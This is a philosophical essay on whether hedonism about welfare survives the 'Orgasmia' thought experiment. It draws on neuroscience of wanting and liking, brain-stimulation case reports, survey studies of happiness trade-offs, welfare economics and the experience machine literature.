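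If the people of Orgasmia have lost the disposition to feel displeasure, none of them resembles Diva, and missing the proof isn't bad for the mathematician. But if she enjoys the thought of having it, the proof would be good for her, so she still lacks something good. This conclusion is weaker, but it also contradicts hedonism. If her pleasure isn't about anything, even the weaker conclusion may not hold. Pallies imagines a flower collector who plans and searches like anyone else, but whose experience is like placidly watching a film of the search. He thinks she doesn't genuinely care about the flowers. An objector who wants to persuade Pallies should therefore describe a mathematician who still enjoys thinking about her theorem.

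Another reply to the conclusion that nothing is bad for the mathematician is that she may still be disposed to be miserable about her failure, and the source of her constant happiness only stops this disposition from showing. In the same way, a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if somebody drops the box.

### "Wanting" and "liking" in the brain

Self-stimulation experiments once seemed to show that electrodes could produce pleasure directly. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes how James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had received brain stimulation. Olds and Peter Milner, who published the discovery in 1954, then let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to get it. They never definitively established where the electrode's tip was, though X-rays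 suggested it was in or near the septal area, deep in the front of the brain. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, later let some of his patients stimulate their own brains.

Working hard for a stimulus shows that an animal wants it, but not that the animal enjoys it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain has separate systems for "wanting", which drives the pursuit of a reward, and "liking", which goes with enjoying it. The quotation marks show that these are technical terms.

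Scott Alexander uses this distinction in *Are wireheads happy?*, a LessWrong post about whether people with such electrodes would be having any fun. He describes a University of Michigan experiment in which researchers gauged how much rats enjoyed a favourite food by counting how often they licked their lips. When the researchers knocked out the "liking" circuit, the rats ate just as much but stopped licking their lips, and brain areas associated with pleasure stayed inactive. When they knocked out the "wanting" circuit, the rats seemed to enjoy the food as much as before but made little effort to find it.

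A rat that eats without enjoyment is almost the reverse of someone in Orgasmia, and a rat that enjoys food without seeking it has lost a want that premise 1 says people keep. But if researchers can disable either system without affecting the other, it should be possible in principle to raise "liking" and leave "wanting" alone, as Orgasmia requires. Alexander draws a more worrying lesson about actual electrodes, because the brain has several routes to "wanting", but several opioid sites must be active together to increase "liking". A wireheaded person could therefore want the current desperately without being happy. Alexander's account is second-hand, since the sources he lists are a website about wireheading and a newspaper article. Lip-licking is also an indirect measure of pleasure.

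Other research supports the distinction, though not every detail of Alexander's account. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes small "hedonic hotspots" in rodent brains, where activity can raise or lower either "liking" or "wanting" depending on the exact location. In the recent rat experiment *Wanting what hurts*, researchers paired a painful target with stimulation of certain neurons in the amygdala, and the rats became attracted to the target. The researchers compare this to addiction, in which "wanting" can grow intense without any "liking" for the same thing, but they point out that no addicted person has received this kind of stimulation.

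A recent review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, describes studies in which people took drugs that block dopamine or followed a diet that reduces its release. They rated the pleasure of food, cocaine or heroin as highly as before but reported less desire for more. The brain-imaging study *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* found that activity in the nucleus accumbens differed between offers of juice people would later accept and ones they would decline, while another region responded to whether the juice arrived. This fits the distinction between wanting and enjoying, but nobody asked the participants how much they enjoyed the juice, and the researchers call their interpretation inferential.

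The experiments show that pleasure and one basic form of motivation can separate, but they don't show that a lifelong ambition would survive constant happiness. As Pallies points out, Berridge says that "wanting" in his sense is only one type of wanting, and not the one we notice most in daily life. Berridge suspects that this type depends mainly on structures below the cortex, whereas more thoughtful desires depend more on the cortex. The mathematician's desire for a proof is of the thoughtful kind.

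### A patient who asked to be happier

One patient came close to choosing Orgasmia for himself. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells a case that the German neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published in 2012. A 33-year-old man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a battery change, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

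| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. The two men settled on 3 volts, which left his happiness and anxiety at roughly normal levels and used less of the battery. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but asked for a higher setting to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks.

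Synofzik refused. He told the patient that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to go up and down, so that good events could feel good. (David Pearce's proposal for a permanently higher baseline of mood would keep such ups and downs.) The patient gave in, but he soon stopped coming to his check-ups. In their article, Synofzik and his colleagues said that doctors needn't go beyond therapeutic levels just because a patient asks, just as patients don't set their own pacemakers. They objected to raising someone's happiness this way because of the lack of evidence that it helps, the risk of serious harm, and the cost, not because they thought it was wrong in itself. Nautilus puts the cost at $70,000 to $120,000 for the device, the operation and hospital care.

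The case is better evidence of pleasure than a rat pressing a lever, because the patient said how he felt before he asked for more. It also shows that stronger stimulation doesn't always mean more happiness, since his anxiety came back at 5 volts. He agreed to go home at 3 volts, so he could still accept less after one day of testing. But he never lived at 4 volts, so we don't know what he would have kept wanting if he had.

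### Whether other wants would fade

Some people who received brain stimulation have lost interest in nearly everything else. Nautilus describes a 1986 case report about a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and could control the stimulation herself. She found it erotic and spent whole days on it, neglecting her husband, children and personal hygiene. By the time her family pressed her to get help, she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

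Her case resembles Orgasmia less than it seems to, because she got the feeling only by operating the control and had to go without it to spend time with her children. In Orgasmia, people feel pleasure whatever they do, so the mathematician loses none of it by going to work. A continuous implant is a closer comparison, but it can change what people want as well as how they feel. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who received brain stimulation along with the drug L-dopa. In the first weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Over time the effects narrowed to a persistent shopping addiction, so she still had wants, including new ones.

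Another reason to expect wants to fade is that pleasure may help to sustain them. Most mathematicians enjoy a good day's work more than a bad one, and someone for whom the two feel the same might slowly stop caring which she has. Yet depression suggests that too little pleasure is the greater danger to motivation. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who treats depression with brain stimulation, told Nautilus that depression's central symptom is the inability to feel pleasure, and that desire and enjoyment drive much of our thinking and behaviour. He said he had never seen hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, in the patients he stimulated in one part of the reward system. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who stimulates a different part of the brain, predicted instead that people with electrodes in the reward system would demand more and more current. Neither was describing people who had been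 blissful for years, so whether their wants would fade in practice remains an open question.

The thought experiment can stipulate that people are happy all the time and still want something else, because hedonism about welfare isn't a theory about brains. It is meant to hold for everyone, including people whose pleasure doesn't affect their wants. Orgasmia separates happiness from getting what you want in order to test which one matters for welfare, just as a chemist might heat a mixture in the dark to test whether heat or light drives a reaction, even if sunlight normally supplies both.

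The objection to hedonism about welfare also works if people's other wants last only briefly. The mathematician still wants her proof on her first evening of constant happiness, and if not having it that evening is bad for her, hedonism is false. But judging Orgasmia as a lasting world requires that she go on wanting the proof. If everyone's other wants faded within a year, Orgasmia would last no more than a year, and after that all its people would be like the gardener.

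## Whether people want things other than their own happiness

Psychological hedonists reject premise 2, because they think that everyone, like the gardener, ultimately wants only pleasure and relief from displeasure.

People usually enjoy getting what they want, so their ordinary pursuits can't show whether psychological hedonists are right. A more informative case is someone who expects one option to make her happier and still picks the other.

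### Choosing the less happy option

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) looked for people who want things other than their own happiness by asking which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one of their 13 scenarios, a job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep, while an otherwise similar job pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves time for only 6 hours of sleep.

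The two answers matched 83 percent of the time on average. The mismatch rate varied a good deal between scenarios, as these examples show. The student figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Option A or option B | Who answered | Expected A to be happier, chose B | Expected B to be happier, chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | Denver patients | 12% | 1% |
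| More sleep or more income | National sample | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Students | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | Students | 35% | 3% |
| A selective college or a more social one | Students | 3% | 22% |
| Thanksgiving at home or saving the airfare | Students | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | Students | 3% | 2% |

For the apple and the orange, the mismatches went each way about equally often, as they would if people had answered both questions a little carelessly. In most other scenarios they went mainly one way. Some of this pattern may arise because people who see both questions together assume that they call for different answers. The average gap between the share who expected an option to be happier and the share who would choose it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when separate groups did.

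The share of mismatched answers also depended on the wording of the happiness question. In Denver, it was 11 percent when the question was about satisfaction with life and 17 percent when it was about feeling happier during a typical week. The 17 percent figure is the relevant one for orgasmia, which guarantees only that people feel happy.

The researchers also asked the students which option would be better for 11 other aspects of life. Once they allowed for the students' own happiness, a sense of purpose best predicted the students' choices, followed by control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. But their own happiness was by far the best single predictor. One more point on its seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point scale of choice, compared with 0.12 for purpose. Happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices,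 and adding all 11 other aspects raised this only to 41 percent. The other aspects mattered more in important decisions. In the choice between a passion and a practical career, happiness accounted for 24 percent of the variation and the other aspects added another 13 percentage points.

Mathematicians who expected success in their work to make them happy would choose the work and also call it the happier option, so a town full of them could produce the 83 percent figure even if psychological hedonism were false. For premise 2, it matters more that most of the Denver and Cornell respondents had at least one mismatch, though very few had mismatches in half or more of the scenarios. Respondents with no mismatches may not have been offered a trade-off that would reveal one. Some Denver patients chose three times between a career that would leave a legacy and an easier one with more income, with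 a different income each time. Among those whose answers changed consistently with the income, 22 percent had a mismatch at one or more of the three income levels, compared with an average of 12 percent at each level.

This scenario is the closest to the mathematician's life, but the results give little support to her example. In Denver, 14 percent expected to be happier in the career with a legacy but chose the income, while only 2 percent expected to be happier with the income but chose the legacy. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, more people chose the money than expected to be happier with it. Few people want money for its own sake, but someone who takes a better-paid job expecting to be less happy in it, and isn't making a mistake, must want the money for something besides her own happiness.

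### Happiness against health, family and money

Later studies asked people to trade happiness directly against other goods. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, had about 4,600 Americans choose between bundles of different aspects of well-being. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, extended the method to 126 aspects. Respondents rated aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes to those ratings, such as a rise of 4 points in their family's happiness or 5 points in another aspect.

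The researchers assumed that a person prefers a change of $\Delta_j$ points in aspect $j$ to a change of $\Delta_k$ points in aspect $k$ if

$$M_j \Delta_j > M_k \Delta_k,$$

where $M_j$ is how much one more point of aspect $j$ is worth to her. If she would rather gain 2 points of health than 6 points of fun, a point of health is worth more than three times as much to her as a point of fun. From more than half a million such choices by 896 people, the researchers estimated that a point of "your children's health" was worth 67 times as much to parents as a point of the average aspect. A point on the usual measures of happiness and life satisfaction was worth only 1.6 to 2 times the average. In a revised summary, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that their respondents valued family, money and health most, though they call happiness important too.

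The estimates measure how much people value one more point of a good, not how much they value all of it. A fairly happy parent with a sick child may care far more about the child's next point of health than about her own next point of happiness, but still be unwilling to give up happiness altogether. The respondents were also online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and didn't represent the American population.

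People may not like to admit that they put their own happiness above their child's health, so the researchers asked which wants someone might play down for fear of looking bad. The answers accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in the estimates, and correcting for them left the ranking largely unchanged.

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, found more support for happiness. They asked people in Britain and the United States to weigh it against income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred happiness to everything except health. They also preferred feeling good, which is the kind of happiness Orgasmia supplies, to being satisfied with life or finding it worthwhile. An earlier version of the paper had nearly 13,000 respondents. LSE's *Would you choose to be happy*, a summary of the research, reports that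 health mattered about as much as happiness, and that richer respondents generally preferred money to happiness.

The two studies disagree about how much happiness matters compared with family and money, perhaps partly because one measured small changes from people's present lives. Both found people who would give up some happiness for something else, which is enough to support premise 2. The disagreement matters more for the overall verdict on Orgasmia. The invented table of scores gave the mathematician 2 out of 10 for satisfaction there, on the assumption that she wants other things four times as strongly as pleasure. If Adler and his colleagues are right, that score is too low for a typical person.

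Orgasmia would satisfy some of the wants that rank highest. "The happiness of you and your family" ranked high in the 2025 study, and people in Orgasmia have it, because their families are as happy as they are. A father who wants only that his children feel good wants something other than his own happiness, and he gets it. The objector has to point to wants that nobody's happiness can satisfy, such as the mother's want that her daughter be healthy.

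### What the answers leave open

A hedonist can say that people want health, money and even purpose as means to later happiness. The researchers tried to rule this out. The 2012 researchers often asked about happiness in life as a whole, which ought to include later happiness, and the 2025 researchers told people to hold every other aspect fixed. It is hard to know whether people managed to do so. Someone who picks better finances over more happiness may well be imagining fewer sleepless nights. When the students explained their mismatches, many mentioned goals such as long-term career success, which they contrasted with short-lived happiness, but they may have expected the career to make them happier in the end. Many others mentioned the happiness of family and friends, which is harder to explain as a want for one's own pleasure.

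People can also be wrong about what will make them happy. *Ecological Engineering* describes how they overlook their own tendency to get used to things, and so expect a higher income to make them happier than it does. This could explain why someone takes a better-paid job and ends up no happier, even if happiness was all she wanted. It doesn't explain the 2012 mismatches, because those respondents chose against their own predictions, whether or not the predictions were right.

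A different sort of mistake might explain these choices. Benjamin and colleagues cite work by Hsee, who thinks that when people choose, they give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things measured in numbers, such as salary. If so, the student who picks the practical career may want only happiness and be bad at choosing it. When asked, 7 percent of the students said that any mismatch between what they chose and what they thought would make them happier was a mistake, and 23 percent expected to regret it. The main results held when these students were excluded. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the researchers accept that people might choose differently if they had to take the job.

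### The parent who prefers the truth

Psychological hedonism owes some of its appeal to a bad argument, which is that because people feel pleasure when they get what they want, the pleasure must have been what they wanted. But the pleasure usually depends on an earlier want for something else. If a mathematician's proof works, she is overjoyed because she wanted the theorem proved, while her dentist, who has never cared about the theorem, feels little.

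The standard counterexample to psychological hedonism is a parent who would rather have her child safe than enjoy a false belief that he is. Suppose a woman's son is on a sinking ship. If she chooses to have him rescued, he will live a long life abroad, but she will believe that he drowned and will grieve for decades. If she lets him drown, she will believe that he is thriving overseas and will be content. Either way, she will immediately forget that she had a choice. Many parents would choose the rescue without hesitating, but psychological hedonism implies that no parent who understood the choice would do so, because letting the son drown would give her much more pleasure and much less pain.

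A hedonist might answer that the mother couldn't bear the guilt of letting him drown, but she would feel it for only a few seconds before she forgot. A few seconds of guilt can't outweigh decades of grief if people choose whatever they expect to bring them the most pleasure overall.

The hedonist could instead claim that people do whatever feels least bad at the moment of choosing. But this doesn't explain why the thought of her son drowning feels so much worse to a mother than the thought of her own long grief. The natural explanation is that she cares whether he lives. If so, she wants him to survive, and the painful thought is part of how that want moves her to act.

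Readers may also not fully believe the part about forgetting, and may picture the mother living with what she did. Surveys about plugging into a machine have the same problem. Rewording the example won't convince a determined psychological hedonist, who can always posit some further feeling behind a choice. But if the theory fits any choice people could make, their actual choices don't support it.

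The mother in Orgasmia wouldn't feel even a few seconds of guilt, because she would feel marvellous whether or not she called a doctor. If she still calls one for her daughter's sake, she isn't doing it to feel better. The thought experiment stipulates that she still wants her daughter to be well, so it isn't evidence about real mothers. But it does show that psychological hedonists have to say a real mother wouldn't cross the street to get her daughter treated if she were sure that her own feelings would never change.

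Psychological hedonism is a claim about everyone, so the case of the sinking ship is a good reason to reject it. The surveys are better evidence that exceptions are common, although we can't learn from them what share of people are gardeners.

### When a happiness score overrules the person

Economists have a version of the Orgasmia objection, which comes from a dispute about how to measure welfare. According to *Determinants of Well-Being*, welfare economists usually treat well-being as the fulfilment of a person's preferences. Since happiness surveys became common, some economists have proposed measuring welfare by the survey scores instead. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, argue that these scores can rank a person as better off in a situation she considers worse.

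They compare an average graduate in Iceland, who has an income of $36,510 and a life expectancy of 81.5 years, with an average person in Sierra Leone who has no schooling, an income of $806 and a life expectancy of 41.8 years. Suppose each has got used to her circumstances, so that they are equally satisfied. Both may still strongly prefer the Icelandic life, and for good reasons. Anyone who goes by satisfaction scores has to say they are equally well off, although neither thinks so.

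Fleurbaey and his colleagues also doubt that people today would think it a minor sacrifice to return to the incomes and life expectancy of the 1960s, even though average satisfaction has stayed fairly stable in most rich countries since then. Benjamin and colleagues asked their students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990. Most preferred 1990 and thought they would be happier born then. Among the rest, more chose 1990 despite expecting to be happier if born in 1950 than did the reverse.

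The principle behind these examples is respect for preferences. If a well-informed person prefers one life she could lead to another, a measure of her welfare should rank the life she prefers higher. If $f$ and $f'$ are two such lives and $W$ is the measure, then

$$\text{if she prefers } f \text{ to } f', \quad W(f) > W(f').$$

A life here includes the feelings in it, so the principle takes pleasure into account but lets the person decide how much it counts. Fleurbaey and his colleagues point out that people don't always welcome pleasant feelings or avoid unpleasant ones, and that some grief reflects the value of what someone has lost. A widow in Orgasmia who wanted to mourn her husband would be unable to.

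Satisfaction scores can violate the principle because they depend on what a person hopes for as well as on how she lives. Suppose a teacher develops kidney disease and needs dialysis three times a week. She rates whole lives, including how she would feel in them, and gives her healthy life 8 out of 10 and her life on dialysis 5. When she was healthy, she hoped for a life she would rate 9, but now she hopes for a 4. Suppose also that the score she reports in a survey is 5, plus her rating of her life, minus the rating she hoped for.

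| | Her rating of the life | What she hoped for | Score she reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| On dialysis | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Her score rises from 4 to 6 when she falls ill, yet she would go back to her old life tomorrow. An official who went by the scores would conclude that kidney disease had done her good and might see no reason to pay for a transplant. Her hopes have adapted, but her preference for health hasn't, and it is the preference that the principle tells us to follow. (If she had stopped wanting health too, the case would be a different one.)

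A hedonist might say that this shows only that satisfaction surveys are a poor measure, since a judgement about one's life isn't a feeling. So suppose she also feels better than before. She has learned from being ill to enjoy small things, and her days are more pleasant on the whole, even with the dialysis. She knows this and still wants her health back. A hedonist about welfare has to say that her life is going better for her than it did before. She is in the position of someone in Orgasmia, except that her happiness comes from getting used to her illness.

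In a later version of the paper, Fleurbaey and colleagues propose measuring welfare by equivalent income, which is the income a person would find just as good as her present situation if it came with good health and whatever else the measure covers. If the teacher earns $40,000 on dialysis and would be equally content to earn $25,000 in good health, her equivalent income is $25,000. Before she fell ill it was $40,000, so the measure ranks her two lives as she does. It would also show what is wrong in Orgasmia, because a mother who would give up most of her salary to have her daughter well has a low equivalent income, however marvellous she feels.

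### How defenders of happiness reply

The economist Richard Layard, whom Fleurbaey and colleagues quote, thinks it is worse not to trust people's happiness, because if we say that contented people are badly off, "we play God and decide what is good for others". This is a fair complaint against an official who overrules the teacher with a list of goods that she doesn't care about. It is less convincing here, because the teacher herself thinks she was better off healthy. In *Well being measurement and fairness*, Fleurbaey makes the same complaint against hedonism, calling it "a perfectionist approach", meaning that it imposes a standard of the good life from outside.

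Another reply is that people know how their own lives feel but are bad at judging lives they aren't living. *Life satisfaction and sustainability* defends survey scores on this ground. *Outcomes in Economic Evaluations of Public Health Interventions* explains that health economists usually value an illness by asking the general public how much they would want to avoid it. Paul Dolan, one of the researchers who asked people to trade happiness for health, similarly began to wonder whether economists should go by the experience of well-being instead. Healthy people may imagine dialysis as unrelieved misery, in which case their preferences rest on a mistake. Fleurbaey and his colleagues accept that such mistakes explain some of what people say they want. The teacher's preference is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because she has lived both lives and knows which was more pleasant.

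*Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* calls the view that well-being is simply a matter of good experiences highly controversial. As a compromise, it suggests treating measures of experience as indicators of one aspect of well-being. A hedonist can't accept this, because it implies that well-being has other aspects.

A more stubborn hedonist can accept everything about the teacher's preferences but deny that they determine how well off she is. He could agree that a government should pay for her transplant because she wants it, just as it should let her vote as she likes, and still think her life is going better on dialysis. Respect for preferences would then be a principle about how to treat people. To use this principle against him, the economist has to add that getting what she prefers is good for the teacher herself, which is very close to premise 4.

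## How the case differs from the experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism about welfare uses a different imaginary case. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it would seem to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose two years of experiences in advance, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Nozick asked whether we would plug in, and he expected most of us to refuse.

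Nozick gave three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. We want to do things, such as write a novel, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also care about what we are like, but someone floating in a tank isn't brave, kind or witty. And the machine would confine us to a reality made by people, with no contact with anything deeper.

Nozick revised the case in *The Examined Life* (1989). In the new version, the choice is for life, and the user forgets having made it. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer everyone a machine, so nobody needs to refuse in order to help others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes this version as better at isolating the choice between pleasure and reality. The philosopher Dan Weijers surveyed students about the earlier version, in which the user comes out every two years, and 9 percent of those who refused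 said something to the effect that coming out would be depressing.

J. J. C. Smart had discussed a cruder device in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. Drawing on experiments by Olds and Milner, he imagined people with separate electrodes in their skulls for the pleasures of eating, drinking and sex. They would work a few hours a week, live in comfort and good health, and spend the rest of their time operating the electrodes. Smart was a utilitarian, but he admitted that this hardly seemed the sort of life that all our moral planning should lead to. He suggested that when we call someone happy, we partly express approval of his kind of contentment, so we might hesitate to call the electrode operator happy even if he never feels discontented.

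### What each case tests

| | Nozick's machine | Smart's electrodes | Orgasmia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people think they are getting what they want? | Yes, but they are often wrong | They know they are only producing sensations | They may know they aren't |
| Are their experiences varied? | As varied as they like | Mostly a few bodily pleasures | Yes, though they always feel equally good |
| Did they choose this? | Yes | Yes, each time they press the switch | The case involves no choice |
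| Who is affected? | One person, though others may plug in too | Perhaps a whole society | Everyone |

The two cases differ most in what people believe. In the experience machine, the mathematician would have the experience of finishing her proof and believe she had finished it. In Orgasmia, she can see the gap in her main lemma and still feel superb.

The machine therefore counts against more theories than Orgasmia does. It is a problem for every mental state theory, meaning any theory on which only a person's own mental states are good or bad for her in themselves. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi 2021) explains that Heathwood's "subjective desire-satisfactionism" is one such theory. On this theory, a person's life goes better when she believes she is getting what she wants, whether or not she is right. It implies that the mathematician would do well in the machine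 but badly in Orgasmia, where she knows she has failed. Someone who holds this theory can agree with the objection to Orgasmia, so refuting the theory requires a case where the person doesn't know what she is missing.

Orgasmia is a cleaner test of hedonism than cases of deception. When readers think about a deceived person, they may be unable to put aside how much it would hurt her to find out. Buscicchi raises this problem for Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who dies content, unaware that his wife cheated on him and his partner stole from the firm. Readers may also be reacting to the cruelty of the people around him. The mathematician has already discovered her failure without being hurt by it, and nobody has wronged her.

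Most of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine don't apply to Orgasmia. The mathematician really does mathematics, even though she doesn't prove her theorem. The mother can be brave and kind. Both live in the real world. Someone who wants only pleasure and contact with reality would refuse the machine, but in Orgasmia she would have everything she wants. So we can't assume that everyone who refuses the machine would object to Orgasmia.

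Readers of the experience machine case must also decide whether to plug in, and that decision brings in distractions. Some of Weijers's students refused because they had responsibilities to other people. Bramble and Christopher Belshaw worry that if the machine erased enough of your memory to make its experiences convincing, it might replace you with somebody else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Nozick's story implicitly guarantees that you survive. Orgasmia avoids both problems because its people keep their memories and never had to make such a decision.

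The experience machine is also a poor test of hedonistic utilitarianism because it is offered to only one person. A hedonistic utilitarian might refuse to plug in because she could produce more pleasure by staying out and persuading two other people to enter. Everyone in Orgasmia is already as happy as she could make them, so she can't object to that world on those grounds. But a case about a whole world can provoke moral reactions that have little to do with how well any one person's life goes.

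### Comparing two lives

Nozick asked what we would choose, but hedonism about welfare is a theory about what is good for us. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* argues that Nozick moved between the two by using "matter" in two senses. "It matters to me" can mean that I care about it or that my welfare depends on it. To show how much these can differ, Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. Nobody enjoys it, and people turn down a cure because all they want is another cigarette. It is hard to believe that smoking is good for them. *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* (Baber 2008) concludes that the machine can't support any theory of welfare, because only someone who already accepts a desire theory should treat our choices as evidence of what is good for us.

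Eden Lin avoids this problem by leaving choices out. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, compares two lives that feel exactly the same from beginning to end. Adam lives a good life in the real world. Bill spends his whole life in a machine. Bill's mother died giving birth to him, a robot plugged him in, and nobody else ever knew that he existed, so nobody is deceiving or neglecting him. Lin's argument is short:

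1. Adam's life is better for him than Bill's life is for Bill.
2. If hedonism is true, it isn't.
3. So hedonism is false.

Lin thinks this gives us some reason to reject hedonism, but doesn't decisively refute it. A convinced hedonist will deny the first step.

We can make the same kind of comparison within Orgasmia. Suppose two mathematicians each write what they take to be a proof of the same theorem. One proof is sound, and the other contains an error that nobody ever notices. Both women feel superb throughout, and their experiences are identical. If life goes better for the woman with the sound proof, then hedonism and every other mental state theory are false.

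An argument against hedonism alone can use two lives that differ from the inside. The second woman can know that she has failed, provided she feels just as good as the first woman for the same length of time. The objection to Orgasmia already relies on this kind of comparison between two equally happy worlds. The comparison doesn't depend on deception, but it leaves open whether the failure itself is bad for her or only her knowledge of it.

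Another explanation, from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, is that we prefer the real-world life in such comparisons because it does more good for other people. A sound proof might help an engineer build a safer bridge. To rule out such benefits, suppose both mathematicians keep their work in a drawer and a fire destroys it after they die. Anyone who still thinks the first woman's life went better for her values something besides the usefulness of her proof.

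Making everything else equal creates a new difficulty, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. Suppose you are nearly certain that hedonism is true, but think there is a small chance $c$ that a sound proof is good for the mathematician in itself, by an amount $b$. The expected benefit of choosing the life with the proof is

$$c\,b,$$

which is greater than zero however small $c$ is. Since the proof costs her no pleasure, you should choose it for her just in case. Your choice shows only that you aren't completely certain of hedonism. In Nozick's original case, reality comes at the cost of a good deal of pleasure. If that pleasure is worth $g$, refusing the machine makes sense only if $c\,b > g$, so a refusal says more about how much you value reality.

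In *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* (2017), Richard Rowland asked 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk which of two equally long and happy lives a stranger should choose for his own sake, one in reality or one in a machine. More than 90 percent chose reality. They couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, although Rowland concluded from their written explanations that very few would have done so. A weakness of the survey is that even a person who leaned strongly towards hedonism could sensibly have picked reality, because the two lives were equally happy.

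Lin's own question is less vulnerable, because he asks which life is better, not which one to choose. It can be wise to choose a life without believing that it is better, just as it can be wise to take a free lottery ticket without believing that it will win. But people might confuse the two questions. A better test for Orgasmia would ask whether the mathematician fares better with the proof and slightly less happiness, say 9.9 out of 10 instead of 10. Those who say yes must think that the proof is worth losing some pleasure.

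### Where our attachment to reality comes from

Even if most people judge Adam's life better than Bill's, a hedonist can ask why. Silverstein's answer begins with Richard Brandt and Peter Railton's psychological theory that we come to want things because they have been accompanied by happiness in the past. For example, someone takes up philosophy because she enjoys it, the enjoyment strengthens her desire, and eventually she wants to do philosophy for its own sake. She would then continue for a while even if it stopped making her happy.

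Silverstein adds Henry Sidgwick's observation, often called the paradox of hedonism, that people who pursue only their own happiness tend not to get it. We therefore learn from experience to care about other things, sometimes more than we care about happiness. We also learn to care about reality, because people who lose touch with it usually suffer. Silverstein thinks our dislike of the machine comes from these lessons, and that we shouldn't trust it because the machine is a rare exception where losing touch with reality does no harm and aiming directly at happiness works. He also argues that the best explanation for why all our desires trace back to happiness is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself.

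The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument works only if psychological hedonism is true. This isn't quite fair, because Silverstein accepts that people want things other than happiness for their own sake, and he is explaining how those wants began. He also says that happiness needn't be their only source, as long as it is a major one.

The argument's weak point is that it infers what is good for us from where our desires came from. Lin compares this with the claim that we have our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. Even if this is true, it doesn't make the judgement that reproducing is good more reliable than our other judgements about value. Similarly, the mathematician may have come to love proofs because solving puzzles delighted her as a child, but that doesn't show that only the delight was ever good for her.

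Silverstein's more modest point, that our intuitions may be unreliable in strange circumstances, also applies to Orgasmia. We have learned from experience that failure hurts, but in Orgasmia it doesn't. If our sense that the mathematician is missing something is only a habit from ordinary life, it is weak evidence. But then a hedonist can't rely on any intuition that the mathematician is doing perfectly well, because that intuition would also be about a strange world.

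### What people say about the machine

Researchers later tested Nozick's prediction about what people would choose, and the results depend heavily on the details of the question. The table shows what share of people chose reality or, in one case, refused a pill.

| Researchers | Choice | Chose reality or refused the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's 1974 machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine for a more pleasant life | 71% |
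| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine to escape a mostly unpleasant future | 74% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that makes life almost entirely pleasant | 47% |
| De Brigard | Leave a machine, with no information about real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave a machine for life in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave a machine for life as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Choose for a stranger who has lived half his life in a machine | 45% |

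Many people who refuse to enter the machine don't seem to accept the terms of the story. Weijers (2014) judged that 34 percent of those who refused had rejected one of his stipulations, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10 percent, in his view, had added something, such as the idea that the machine was scary or unnatural. Buscicchi doubts that the second group was mistaken, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. If we discard both groups and assume they don't overlap, 47 of every 100 people surveyed still refuse and 16 accept. About three quarters of the remaining answers therefore favour reality, so misunderstanding alone can't explain the result.

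Philosophers also often fail to follow the instructions. Guido Löhr compared them with other people in a study published online in 2018. Among those who preferred reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the others ignored or added to the terms of the story. One philosopher wrote that he couldn't ignore his dependents, and another that his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the case, though they were slightly more consistent than the others. It would therefore be hard to dismiss the other surveys on the ground that only trained philosophers can judge such cases.

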